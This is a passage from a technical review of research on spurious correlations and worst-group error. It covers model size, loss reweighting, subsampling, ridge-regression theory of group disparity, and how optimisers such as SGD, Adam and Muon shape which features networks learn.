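The study used two datasets: Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, and the CelebA hair-colour task, where the spurious feature is sex. Each combination of class and spurious feature counts as a group, so each dataset has four. The smallest group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, at about 1.2% of the training images, and the smallest in CelebA is blond men. The reweighted loss divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data.

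For CelebA, the researchers trained 10-layer residual networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of features. They then mixed these at random into between 1 and 10,000 new features and fitted logistic regression to them.

| Model, trained with the reweighted loss | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
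| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with model size in both cases. Without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size. Increasing size therefore removed the benefit of reweighting but did not create the harm in ordinary training.

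The pattern also appears without SGD. The CelebA networks were trained with SGD and momentum, but the Waterbirds models were trained with L-BFGS and a tiny penalty on the weights.

### The optimal classifier as a baseline

Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each example had 100 core features, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a variance of 100. It also had 100 spurious features, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the spurious attribute and a variance of only 1. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%.

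Larger models hurt the worst group only when the majority's share of the data was high enough and the spurious features were informative enough relative to the core ones. This relative informativeness was measured as the core variance divided by the spurious variance. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the signal in the spurious features, large models did best.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the optimal classifier for this data. The average of the core features, x̄, has a variance of 1 around the class, and the spurious features reveal the attribute a almost perfectly. For the unweighted mixture, the best classifier predicts the sign of

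2x̄ + log(0.9/0.1) a

Without a requirement to treat the groups equally, the best possible classifier misclassifies 1.8% of the majority and 54% of the minority, so the large models' 55% error on the minority is close to what it would produce. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, that relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions as long as new data resemble the training data.

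Under the reweighted loss, which counts all groups equally, the best classifier ignores the spurious features and misclassifies 16% of every group. The large models' error rate on the minority is more than three times as high, and they behave much as if they had been trained without the weights.

### What it costs to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect using the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. They analyse a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many pure noise features.

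The noise makes memorisation possible. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so adding one example's noise vector to w changes that example's score but barely affects the others. But every memorised example makes w longer, so the shortest solution tends to memorise as little as possible.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 950 in the majority and 50 in the minority. Each example has a spurious feature and a core feature, both either +1 or −1. The spurious feature matches the class for every majority example and for no minority example. The core feature matches the class for 90% of each group. Each example also has its own noise vector of length 1, at right angles to all the other noise vectors.

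1. A model that uses only the spurious feature, with a weight of 1, gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1.
2. Each minority example needs another 2 units of margin from its noise vector, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared length of w. The total is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.
3. A model that uses only the core feature gets 100 examples wrong and has to memorise them all. Its squared length is 1 + 100 × 4 = 401.

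A solution that relies on the spurious feature is shorter because it leaves half as many exceptions to memorise. The shortest solution combines the features, with a weight of 0.67 on the spurious one and 0.32 on the core one, and memorises the remaining errors. Its squared length is about 143. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, where the spurious feature always determines the prediction because it has the larger weight. The model therefore gets the entire minority wrong, despite a training error of zero. Using the core feature alone would have given a 10% error rate in both groups.

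The general proof follows the same reasoning. The squared length of a solution based on the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while that of a solution based on the noisier core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. If the majority is at least 2,000 times as large as the minority and there are enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model trained on the reweighted loss without noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter.

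The theorem describes the solution that gradient descent tends towards, not how it gets there. An optimiser that minimises the loss with a vanishing penalty on the squared weights reaches the same solution. Gradient descent differs only in that it tends towards this solution without a penalty.

### Two failures with a perfect core feature

This explanation assumes that the core feature is often wrong, but a clear photograph of a bird should be enough to identify it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore studied tasks in which the core feature determines the class perfectly and a linear boundary can separate the classes. The simplest such task is the one in the two-weight model of early training, where the maximum-margin solution ignores the spurious feature. They found two reasons why trained classifiers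 may rely on the spurious feature anyway.

**Geometric skew** affects the maximum-margin solution itself. Small groups tend to contain fewer difficult examples, so a short weight vector is enough to separate them. Suppose the core feature, multiplied by the class, can be as low as 0.2 in the majority, but the few minority examples in the training data all happen to have a value of 1. With a spurious feature of +1 or −1, the conditions are

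majority: 0.2 w_c + w_s ≥ 1

minority: w_c − w_s ≥ 1

Using the core feature alone requires w_c = 5. The shortest solution is w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67, with a length of about 1.8. It classifies the training data perfectly and makes no errors on new majority examples with a core value of at least 0.2, but it misclassifies every new minority example with a core value below 0.4. Adding more minority examples, including difficult ones, would change this, but more training would not.

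Nagarajan and colleagues put limits on the spurious weight. Let r be the length of the shortest core-only solution for the minority, divided by the length of the shortest one for all the data. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, w_s is at least 0.8, and as r approaches 1, w_s approaches zero. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the length of the shortest solution grew with the number of examples. The researchers treat this as an observation and suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

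**Statistical skew** comes from the slow convergence of gradient descent. The two-weight model has an exact solution if both features have a strength of 1 and the loss is exp(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss. With a majority share of α, gradient flow from zero gives

majority margin = log(1 + 2αt)

minority margin = log(1 + 2(1 − α)t)

The spurious weight is half the difference between the margins, and the core weight is half their sum. At α = 0.9, the spurious weight rises to about 1.1 and never falls. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is 0.26 at time 100, 0.13 at time 10,000 and 0.08 at time 1,000,000, so halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. Meanwhile, the model misclassifies new minority examples whose core feature is unusually weak. Nagarajan and colleagues prove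 that the ratio declines as 1/log t more generally, and that it declines more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

One experiment isolated the statistical effect in neural networks by making two copies of a set of images and adding a spurious feature that matched the class in one copy and contradicted it in the other. It then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition doesn't change the maximum-margin solution because it adds no new constraints. Yet networks trained on the repeated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

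Unlimited training would eliminate only the statistical failure, and real training stops long before that. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the last layers of networks with SGD and found that they had not converged to the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The maximum-margin theory may therefore explain the direction of the harm better than its size.

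### Signs of memorisation in real networks

In the two-weight model, the minority's errors eventually forced gradient descent to use the core feature. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how noise removes that pressure. They trained a linear model on data where the spurious feature had a 90% correlation with the label and was five times as strong as the core feature. Without noise features, the model also switched to the core feature, but when they were included, it memorised the minority and kept relying on the spurious feature.

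They also looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. They scored each training image by estimating how much the network's confidence in the right answer would fall if that image were left out of training. Minority images scored higher than majority ones. Some difference is expected, because removing one of a few dozen similar pictures takes away more information than removing one of thousands. But the scores became similar when they changed the loss to emphasise images that a network misclassified when it had not trained on them. This change also raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%, so the extra memorisation was at least partly avoidable.

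Experiments that alter trained networks also suggest that the networks memorize minority examples. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), altering selected parts of a network substantially reduced accuracy on minority groups but hardly affected the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that, on CelebA, removing the neurons most critical to individual minority examples reduced the group's training accuracy less than removing those critical to examples from other groups. This would be expected if the network had stored minority examples one by one.

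### Why weights fade and discarding data can help

Giving an example a weight of q has a simple effect when the loss is exponential:

q exp(−margin) = exp(−(margin − log q))

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as requiring log 100 ≈ 4.6 more units of margin. This matters a great deal when typical margins are around 5, but little when they are around 50. On separable data the margins grow without limit, so the effect of any fixed weight on the boundary fades, and the maximum-margin solution does not depend on the weights.

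*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that importance weights strongly affected ordinary networks early in training, but that for most ratios up to 256 to 1 the final result was indistinguishable from unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account based on the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found in a small replication that the effect of the weights faded in the same way.

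Re-weighting the loss can still help if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it had learned all the distinctions fairly evenly by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class. Loss weights proportional to one over that square root make the learning times about equal, but training ends at the same solution with or without them.

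Subsampling, which randomly discards majority examples until the groups are equal, does change the final solution. In the example with 1,000 points, it leaves 50 from each group:

| Training data | Squared length, spurious feature only | Squared length, core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority and 50 minority | 201 | 401 |
| 50 majority and 50 minority | 201 | 41 |

The spurious solution still requires memorising 50 exceptions, but the core solution now requires memorising only 10. The shortest combined solution puts no weight on the spurious feature, and the error rate is 10% in both groups.

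Sagawa and colleagues found the same with real images. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the data with weighted examples, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for classes. In its approximate formula, the maximum-margin classifier's worst-class error falls as the majority's sample shrinks.

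Balancing the classes, which requires no group labels, is less reliable. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks for longer than usual. On CelebA and a collection of online comments, weighting the smaller class more heavily or showing its examples more often improved worst-group accuracy at first, but accuracy on the worst group then collapsed, probably because the networks overfitted the few minority examples in that class. Discarding data from the larger class avoided this collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because it also removed most of the rare pictures of landbirds on water.

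The advantage of discarding data can disappear when the model cannot separate the training examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse a linear model with fewer parameters than examples and the squared loss. Let π be the minority class's share, at most one half, and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

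(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the formula gives 7. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the paper's formulas give an error of 5.5% in both classes with this weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Once δ reaches 2π, no weight can equalise the errors. Weighting thus fails when a model has too much freedom for its data, and this limit is lower for smaller minorities.

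### Core features that the last layer neglects

A network can classify the minority badly even if it has learned to recognise the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds images with different correlations between bird type and background, then tested them on the original images and on birds against plain grey.

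| Training images in which bird and background match | Worst-group accuracy, original pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a misleading background, all three networks recognised birds about equally well. They had been pretrained on other photographs, which may have supplied much of this ability. But Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results without pretraining, using images that showed a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. It could not do so when the digit matched the class in every training image and the harder picture was a car or truck.

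One remedy is to keep the trained network but replace its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by about four points on each. In these cases, gradient descent had learned the core feature but given it too little weight in the final decision.

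Later work has narrowed the claim. Hill and colleagues varied the group ratio in both the training and held-out data while keeping the amount of data constant, and found that retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The gains therefore come mostly from the balanced data, and gradient descent on unbalanced data misweights the same features again. Retraining had seemed to help even when the two sets were equally unbalanced, which would have suggested that its implicit bias was correcting that of the initial training. However, some CelebA networks that had done badly after weighted training performed well once retrained with balanced classes, so their features had remained useful.

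Retraining only the last layer may also not be enough. According to *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), a single feature that reaches this layer often mixes core and spurious information, so retraining can't suppress the spurious part without losing some of the core part. The paper's solution also retrains the earlier step that combines information from different parts of the image, where a bird and its background are still separate.

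### Penalties, pretraining and step size

Sagawa and colleagues' results depend on how the large models are trained. A much stronger penalty on the squared parameters reduced the worst-group error of their reweighted models but raised the average error. The models that did best on the minority no longer fitted the training data exactly, so the example weights affected the result again. The penalty did not help models trained without example weights, and on CelebA a small network was still the best even when the penalty was used. In the 2018 experiments, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore the effect of example weights.

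Larger models do not always do worse on minority groups. When LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of different sizes to completion, the larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy, provided the researchers had balanced the classes suitably. Pretraining may make the core feature easy enough to use that relying on it is no longer harder than memorising the minority examples.

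These comparisons change the loss, the data or the starting point. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large step sizes make networks less dependent on spurious features. Because the step size can change while the data, the model and the loss stay the same, this is more direct evidence that how gradient descent is run affects which solution a large model reaches.

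## Model size and joint training in ridge regression

Bell and Sagun trained networks to find out whether joint training widened the gap between an easy and a hard group. Subramonian and colleagues calculate the gap for ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. Ridge regression has an exact formula for its solution, so they get each group's error without simulating gradient descent.

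### Two groups and a random projection

Each example belongs to one of two groups and has d features. In group s, the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ_s. The label is

y = x·w_s + noise of variance σ_s²

The weight vectors w₁ and w₂ are also random, and the groups may have similar or different rules. The groups can differ in size, but the main results are for groups of equal size.

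To vary the size of the model, the theory multiplies the d features by a random matrix S, which gives m new numbers. Training adjusts only the m weights η on these numbers:

prediction = (Sᵀx)·η

In Subramonian and colleagues' description, this is a linear two-layer neural network with a random first layer that never changes. With n training examples, two ratios summarise the problem:

φ = d/n, the number of features per example

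ψ = m/n, the number of parameters per example

The model is overparameterised when ψ is above 1.

A group's error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and x·w_s, so it excludes noise in the test labels. The amplification ratio is Bell and Sagun's k, calculated from these errors with both gaps taken as absolute values.

### What the theorem provides

Theorem 3.1 applies when n, d and m are all large and their ratios stay fixed. The randomness in the data and the projection then averages out, and each group's error approaches the sum of two terms. One comes from noise in the training labels, and the other would remain even without that noise.

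Both terms depend on a few unknown numbers defined by fixed-point equations, in which each unknown appears on both sides. Three unknowns describe how the data and the penalty together shrink the weights, and three more are needed for squared errors. The simplest case needs only one equation of the first kind. If the model is extremely wide, the projection only rescales the penalty. If every feature in group s also has the same variance a_s, and p_s is the group's share, the equation is

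e = φ / (λ + p₁a₁/(1 + a₁e) + p₂a₂/(1 + a₂e))

The number e measures how easily the model can fit one example without affecting the others. A computer can solve the equation by repeatedly substituting its latest estimate of e into the right side. With two features per example, equal groups, variances of 0.5 and 1, and λ = 2, a first guess of 0 leads to 0.727, then 0.809, and the estimates soon settle at 0.815. The errors follow from e and its sensitivity to λ. As one group's share of the data approaches 1, its error approaches that of a model trained on that group alone.

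### Small models and large ones

Subramonian and colleagues tested balanced groups with feature variances of 0.5 and 1 and no spurious correlation. Overparameterised models amplified the gap, while smaller ones reduced it. The ratio peaked near φ = 1, ψ = 1 and φ = ψ. The first two are interpolation thresholds, where a model is just flexible enough to fit its training data exactly and a little noise can greatly distort its weights. At φ = ψ, the number of parameters equals the number of features. For ridge regression without the projection, the ratio was above 1 throughout.

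Two short calculations, which are not in the paper, suggest why model size matters. The first assumes small models and unlimited data, with w₁ and w₂ both of length 1 and differing by a vector of length 1. A model with m parameters can represent only a share m/d of each rule, so separate training leaves an error of a_s(1 − m/d). In joint training, group 2 counts twice as much as group 1 because its features have twice the variance, so the shared rule lies two thirds of the way from w₁ to w₂.

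| m/d | Separate errors, groups 1 and 2 | Joint errors, groups 1 and 2 | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.36 and 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.25 and 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.23 and 0.13 | 9.9 |

In the first two rows, joint training raises the error for both groups, yet the gap between them narrows. With separate models, group 2 has the larger error because a small model misses the same share of each rule, and this produces a larger error in group 2, whose features vary more. The compromise between the rules in joint training mainly raises group 1's error, bringing it closer to group 2's.

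Suppose an extremely wide model has twice as many features as examples, both groups follow the same rule of length 1, and the label noise variance is 1. Without a penalty, separate models have errors of 0.71 and 1.08, while the joint model has errors of 1.00 and 2.00. The gap between the groups is 2.67 times as large with joint training, even though they share the same rule.

Label noise causes this amplification. When each group has its own model, larger features make the weights less sensitive to noise but increase the error that any mistake in the weights produces. The two effects cancel, so noise adds 0.33 to the error in each group. A joint model uses the same weights for both groups, and mistakes in those weights add twice as much error for group 2 as for group 1.

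The ratio falls to 1.12 with ten features per example and rises to 10.3 with 1.25. Part of that peak comes from sample size. At 1.25 features per example, the joint model is close to its threshold, but each separate model has half as many examples and so has 2.5 features per example. Combining the groups moves the model closer to the threshold, which would raise its error even if the two groups were identical.

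### A penalty as a substitute for training time

The theory includes a penalty λ but no training steps, so Subramonian and colleagues set λ = 1/t, where t is the training time, to make predictions about training. They take this rule from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), which compared ridge regression with gradient flow from zero.

Along a direction in which the features have variance c, the two methods recover these fractions of the unpenalised solution:

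ridge regression: c/(c + λ)

gradient flow: 1 − exp(−ct)

Ridge regression therefore also favours high-variance directions. With λ = 0.2, it recovers 83% where c = 1 and 33% where c = 0.1. Gradient flow at time 5 recovers 99% and 39%, respectively.

Ali and colleagues compare the errors by separating the missing signal from the fitted noise. Gradient flow never misses a larger share of the signal than ridge regression, because exp(−ct) is at most 1/(1 + ct). It may fit more of the noise, but never more than 1.2985 times as much. The limit on the error is the square of this number, so gradient flow's error in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every t. For predictions on new examples, their proof requires averaging over rules whose directions are all equally likely. The largest ratio in the simulation they plot was 1.22.

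The guarantee applies to the error of a model fitted to data with one rule and one noise level, not to the gap in error between groups. If ridge regression had errors of 1.0 and 1.2 on two groups, a factor of 1.69 would allow gradient flow to have errors of 1.5 and 1.2, reversing the gap. The theory's predictions about training time are therefore approximate, even for linear models.

The table extends the wide-model calculation, with two features per example, to different penalties.

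| Penalty λ | Matching training time | Separate errors, groups 1 and 2 | Joint errors, groups 1 and 2 | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.47 and 0.90 | 0.45 and 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 and 0.90 | 0.41 and 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.66 and 1.06 | 0.72 and 1.45 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.70 and 1.08 | 0.96 and 1.91 | 2.53 |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 0.71 and 1.08 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 2.67 |

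This agrees with the paper's prediction that the ratio stays near 1 after short training and rises with longer training in overparameterised models. However, a ratio near 1 may only mean that the models have learned little. Before training, every model predicts zero for everyone, so the errors are 0.5 and 1.0 under both joint and separate training, and the ratio is exactly 1.

Stopping training at the right time can still avoid amplification. At λ = 2, both groups have lower errors under joint training than under separate training, and the ratio is slightly below 1. Subramonian and colleagues similarly conclude that there may be an optimal penalty or training time that avoids amplification.

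Real networks have not always followed this course. In Bell and Sagun's experiments, amplification peaked early in training. Their networks also learned their own features, which a model with a fixed first layer cannot do.

### Digits with flipped labels

Joint training can also narrow the gap between groups. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, Subramonian and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in one group and 25% in the other. The gap was smaller under joint training than under separate training.

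This can happen in linear regression without a penalty, for example. If the labels are coded as −1 and +1, flipping 5% of them creates noise with a variance of 0.19, and flipping 25% creates a variance of 0.75. In this example, the groups are otherwise the same, and each has four examples per feature.

- A separate model's error is a third of its group's noise variance, which gives 0.063 for the cleaner group and 0.25 for the noisier one.
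- The joint model has eight examples per feature, so its error is a seventh of the average noise variance, or 0.067 in both groups.

The gap disappears because both groups use the same weights. The noisier group gains a great deal from the other group's cleaner labels, and the cleaner group loses almost nothing. In the wide-model example, sharing one set of weights had the opposite effect because the groups differed in feature variance instead of label noise.

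In practice, flipping labels also changes the rule that best predicts them. The average label for a clear positive example is 0.9 in the cleaner group and 0.5 in the noisier one, so a shared model cannot fit both groups exactly. The experiment also differed from the theory's setting in using a convolutional network trained with Adam for 80 steps.

### When the separate gap is close to zero

Dividing the joint model's error gap by the separate models' gap can make a trivial disparity look severe when the separate gap is small. If separate models have errors of 0.200 and 0.201 and a joint model has errors of 0.200 and 0.205, the ratio is 5, although the joint gap is only 0.005. If the separate errors are 0.10 and 0.30 and the joint errors are 0.10 and 0.50, the ratio is only 2, but the gap has grown by 0.20.

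The ratio is also unstable in the first case. If another training sample gave separate errors of 0.200 and 0.202, it would fall from 5 to 2.5. The same problem appears in the theory. In one limiting case, Subramonian and colleagues find that the ratio approaches

c / |c − 1|

where c is 1 when the groups have equal label noise. The ratio is 2 at c = 2 and 11 at c = 1.1, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. A bright area in a diagram of this ratio may therefore indicate a small denominator more than a large disparity.

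Because both gaps are absolute values, the ratio also does not show which group has the larger error. In the small-model table at m/d = 0.9, joint training at least doubles both groups' errors and shifts the larger error from group 2 to group 1. The ratio is still exactly 1, as it would be if joint training had changed nothing. Reporting the four errors would avoid all of these problems.

### How much of the gap to attribute to gradient descent

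In the wide-model example, the ratio rises from about 1 to 2.67 while the data and the model stay the same, so training time alone can determine whether there is amplification. However, any program that solves ridge regression with a shrinking penalty produces the same disparity. In this theory, gradient descent matters as one way of applying an ℓ2 penalty.

In this example, if the rule's weights are drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, ridge regression with λ = 2 has the lowest average error that any method can reach with these training examples. Its gap is 0.41. Without a penalty the gap is 1.00, and the extra 0.59 comes from fitting the noise. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs to convergence fits the noise because the loss is lowest at an exact fit. Any other solver that returned the smallest exact fit would do the same.

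When a model has more parameters than examples, gradient descent itself favors small weights. Started from zero, it finds the exact fit with the smallest weight norm, without the explicit penalty that ridge regression uses to keep weights small.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent's excess error is always within a constant factor of ridge regression's if the stopping time matches the penalty. For some problems, however, ridge regression's error shrinks more slowly than gradient descent's by a power of the sample size, even with the best penalty. This is compatible with the results of Ali and colleagues, who found that the errors of the best-tuned versions differ by at most 22% when averaged over rules in all directions. One reason for the gap is that gradient descent recovers the strongest directions exponentially fast,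 whereas a fixed penalty continues to shrink them. A group whose rule lies mostly along high-variance features could therefore do better under gradient descent than the ridge regression theory suggests. Wu and colleagues also show that one pass of SGD can do much better or much worse than full gradient descent, so λ = 1/t does not automatically apply to it.

For classification, the connection is looser. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares the points on gradient descent's path with the solutions of a penalised loss. For any smooth convex loss, the ratio of matched points' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. Two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of inputs spread evenly in all directions, so the bound allows one method to treat a group much worse than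 the other does.

### Activations, data and later work

The theory assumes normally distributed features and a linear network. It measures error as squared distance, which may not rank the groups in the same order as classification accuracy does. Unlike the theory's network, ordinary networks apply a nonlinear activation function between layers and train the first layer.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* includes the activation but still keeps the first layer random and fixed. It proves that a sufficiently wide network of this kind makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the network has no penalty. This hidden penalty grows with the share of the activation's output that is nonlinear. With 2,000 examples and 400 features in each of the core and spurious parts, it was about 0.05 for the tanh activation and 0.005 for a nearly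 linear one.

The hidden penalty affects disparities between groups. With more examples than features, linear regression without a penalty does not rely on the spurious features on average. A moderate penalty makes it rely on them because it shrinks the core weights, leaving part of the label for the spurious features to explain. Under the paper's conditions, the penalty with the lowest average error lies in a range where a larger penalty increases this reliance. A penalty can therefore reduce one disparity, by limiting the effect of noise, while increasing another. Training for less time has much the same effect as a larger penalty, so it is not a general remedy.

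In a later talk, Subramonian and colleagues listed cases their theory still needed to cover, including more than two groups, missing features, unknown group membership, data that are not normally distributed, and very wide networks in which every layer is trained. Subramonian and Dohmatob have released a program, auto-fpt, that automates the kind of calculation behind Theorem 3.1. It could make some of these cases easier to work out, but users must still specify how the groups' data are distributed.

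## The same data trained with different optimisers

In ridge regression, any solver that applies the same penalty produces the same gap between groups. Deep networks usually have many solutions with almost no training loss, so the optimiser can affect which one a developer gets. The most direct test of this effect changes only the optimiser, but Leino and colleagues' comparison of SGD with L-BFGS and SMO may also have changed the strength of the penalty, and Bachoc and colleagues' runs with AdamW and XGBoost changed other settings or the kind of model. More recent experiments come closer to changing only the optimiser.

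### From a gradient to an update

SGD moves each weight by the step size η times its gradient g, so a weight with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far.

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

w ← w − η m / √v

Dividing by √v removes most of the gradient's scale. On the first step, every weight moves by η, and its gradient determines only the direction. RMSProp, an older method, divides in the same way but does not average the gradient itself.

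Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition writes the gradient matrix as G = U S Vᵀ, where S lists the strengths of separate directions of change. Muon drops S, so that all these directions get the same strength:

W ← W − η U Vᵀ

In practice Muon also uses momentum, and it approximates the decomposition to save time.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does not equalise anything directly. It takes a step of fixed length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

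w̃ = w + ρ g / ‖g‖

w ← w − η × (gradient at w̃)

Equalising the size of weight updates should weaken the preference for a dominant feature, because the stronger feature's weight no longer grows faster than the others. However, each unit of that weight still changes the score more.

The two-weight model of core and spurious features shows when this helps. The table describes the model's first training step for a core feature of strength 1 and a majority of 90%. The last two columns give the change in the minority's margin per unit increase in the majority's margin.

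| Strength of the spurious feature | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, gradient descent | Minority's change, gradient descent | Minority's change, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.52 | −0.33 |

Adam makes the two weights equal in every row. This protects the minority group when the spurious feature has the larger gradient, but harms it when the core feature does. In the first row, gradient descent would have given the core feature more weight than the spurious one, and Adam removes that difference.

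In a real network, individual weights do not correspond to features, so equal steps for all weights do not necessarily produce equal progress on all features. Muon's directions within a matrix may be closer to features, but outside simple models this is also only an analogy.

### Equal steps are not equal progress

A slow optimiser can look biased merely because it has made less progress in training. In the two-weight model with a spurious strength of 2, gradient flow misclassifies every minority example at time 5 and classifies them all correctly at time 20. If two runs used the same optimiser for the same number of steps, but one had a quarter of the other's step size, the run with smaller steps could therefore look biased and the other unbiased.

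Optimisers can differ in speed by far more than fourfold. In the privacy study *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026), small networks trained on 500 images with Adam or Muon reached a training loss of around 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 iterations, while those trained with SGD needed a million.

A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate (the step size) separately for each optimiser, then either comparing models at the same training loss or training them until the disparity stops changing. Similar test accuracy is a weaker check, because errors on a small minority barely affect it.

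### A faint pixel and a bright one

*To Use or not to Use Muon*, by Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, begins with a network of two linear layers, trained on the squared error from very small weights. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each feature has a strength s, a singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs, and σ is how much of that strength the network has learned so far. Gradient flow gives

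dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, which start near zero. The network therefore makes little progress on a feature for a long time, then learns it rapidly. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns features in order from strongest to weakest.

For Muon the theory uses a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which has no momentum and computes the decomposition exactly. Both layers then grow at a constant rate, and

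σ = min(t², s)

All features grow at the same rate until each reaches its full strength, so the weakest finishes first. The table applies the two formulas to a strong feature with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1, with gradient flow starting at σ = 0.001. Each optimiser has its own unit of time, so times can be compared between features under the same optimiser but not between optimisers.

| Time | Gradient flow: strong feature learned | Gradient flow: weak feature learned | Spectral: strong feature learned | Spectral: weak feature learned |
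|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 6% | 25% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Both methods end at the same solution, so in this model the optimiser affects only the order of learning. In nonlinear networks, the order might also change the final result.

The researchers tested this with a small convolutional network and handwritten digits. Every training image had one extra lit pixel, whose position depended on the digit. The digit's shape and the pixel both identified the class in every training image, so the loss did not favour either. To find out which the network used, they tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel that belonged to a different digit.

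At the default pixel intensity, the SGD network relied on the shape for much longer than the Muon network did. Its accuracy on digits without the pixel stayed close to its ordinary test accuracy until the accuracy without the pixel peaked, while the two accuracies separated earlier for Muon. When the shape and pixel indicated different digits, the final SGD network more often followed the shape and the final Muon network more often followed the pixel. The SGD network's accuracies had stabilised in a run of 100 epochs, ten times the usual length, so its reliance on the shape was not just a stage before it switched to the pixel.

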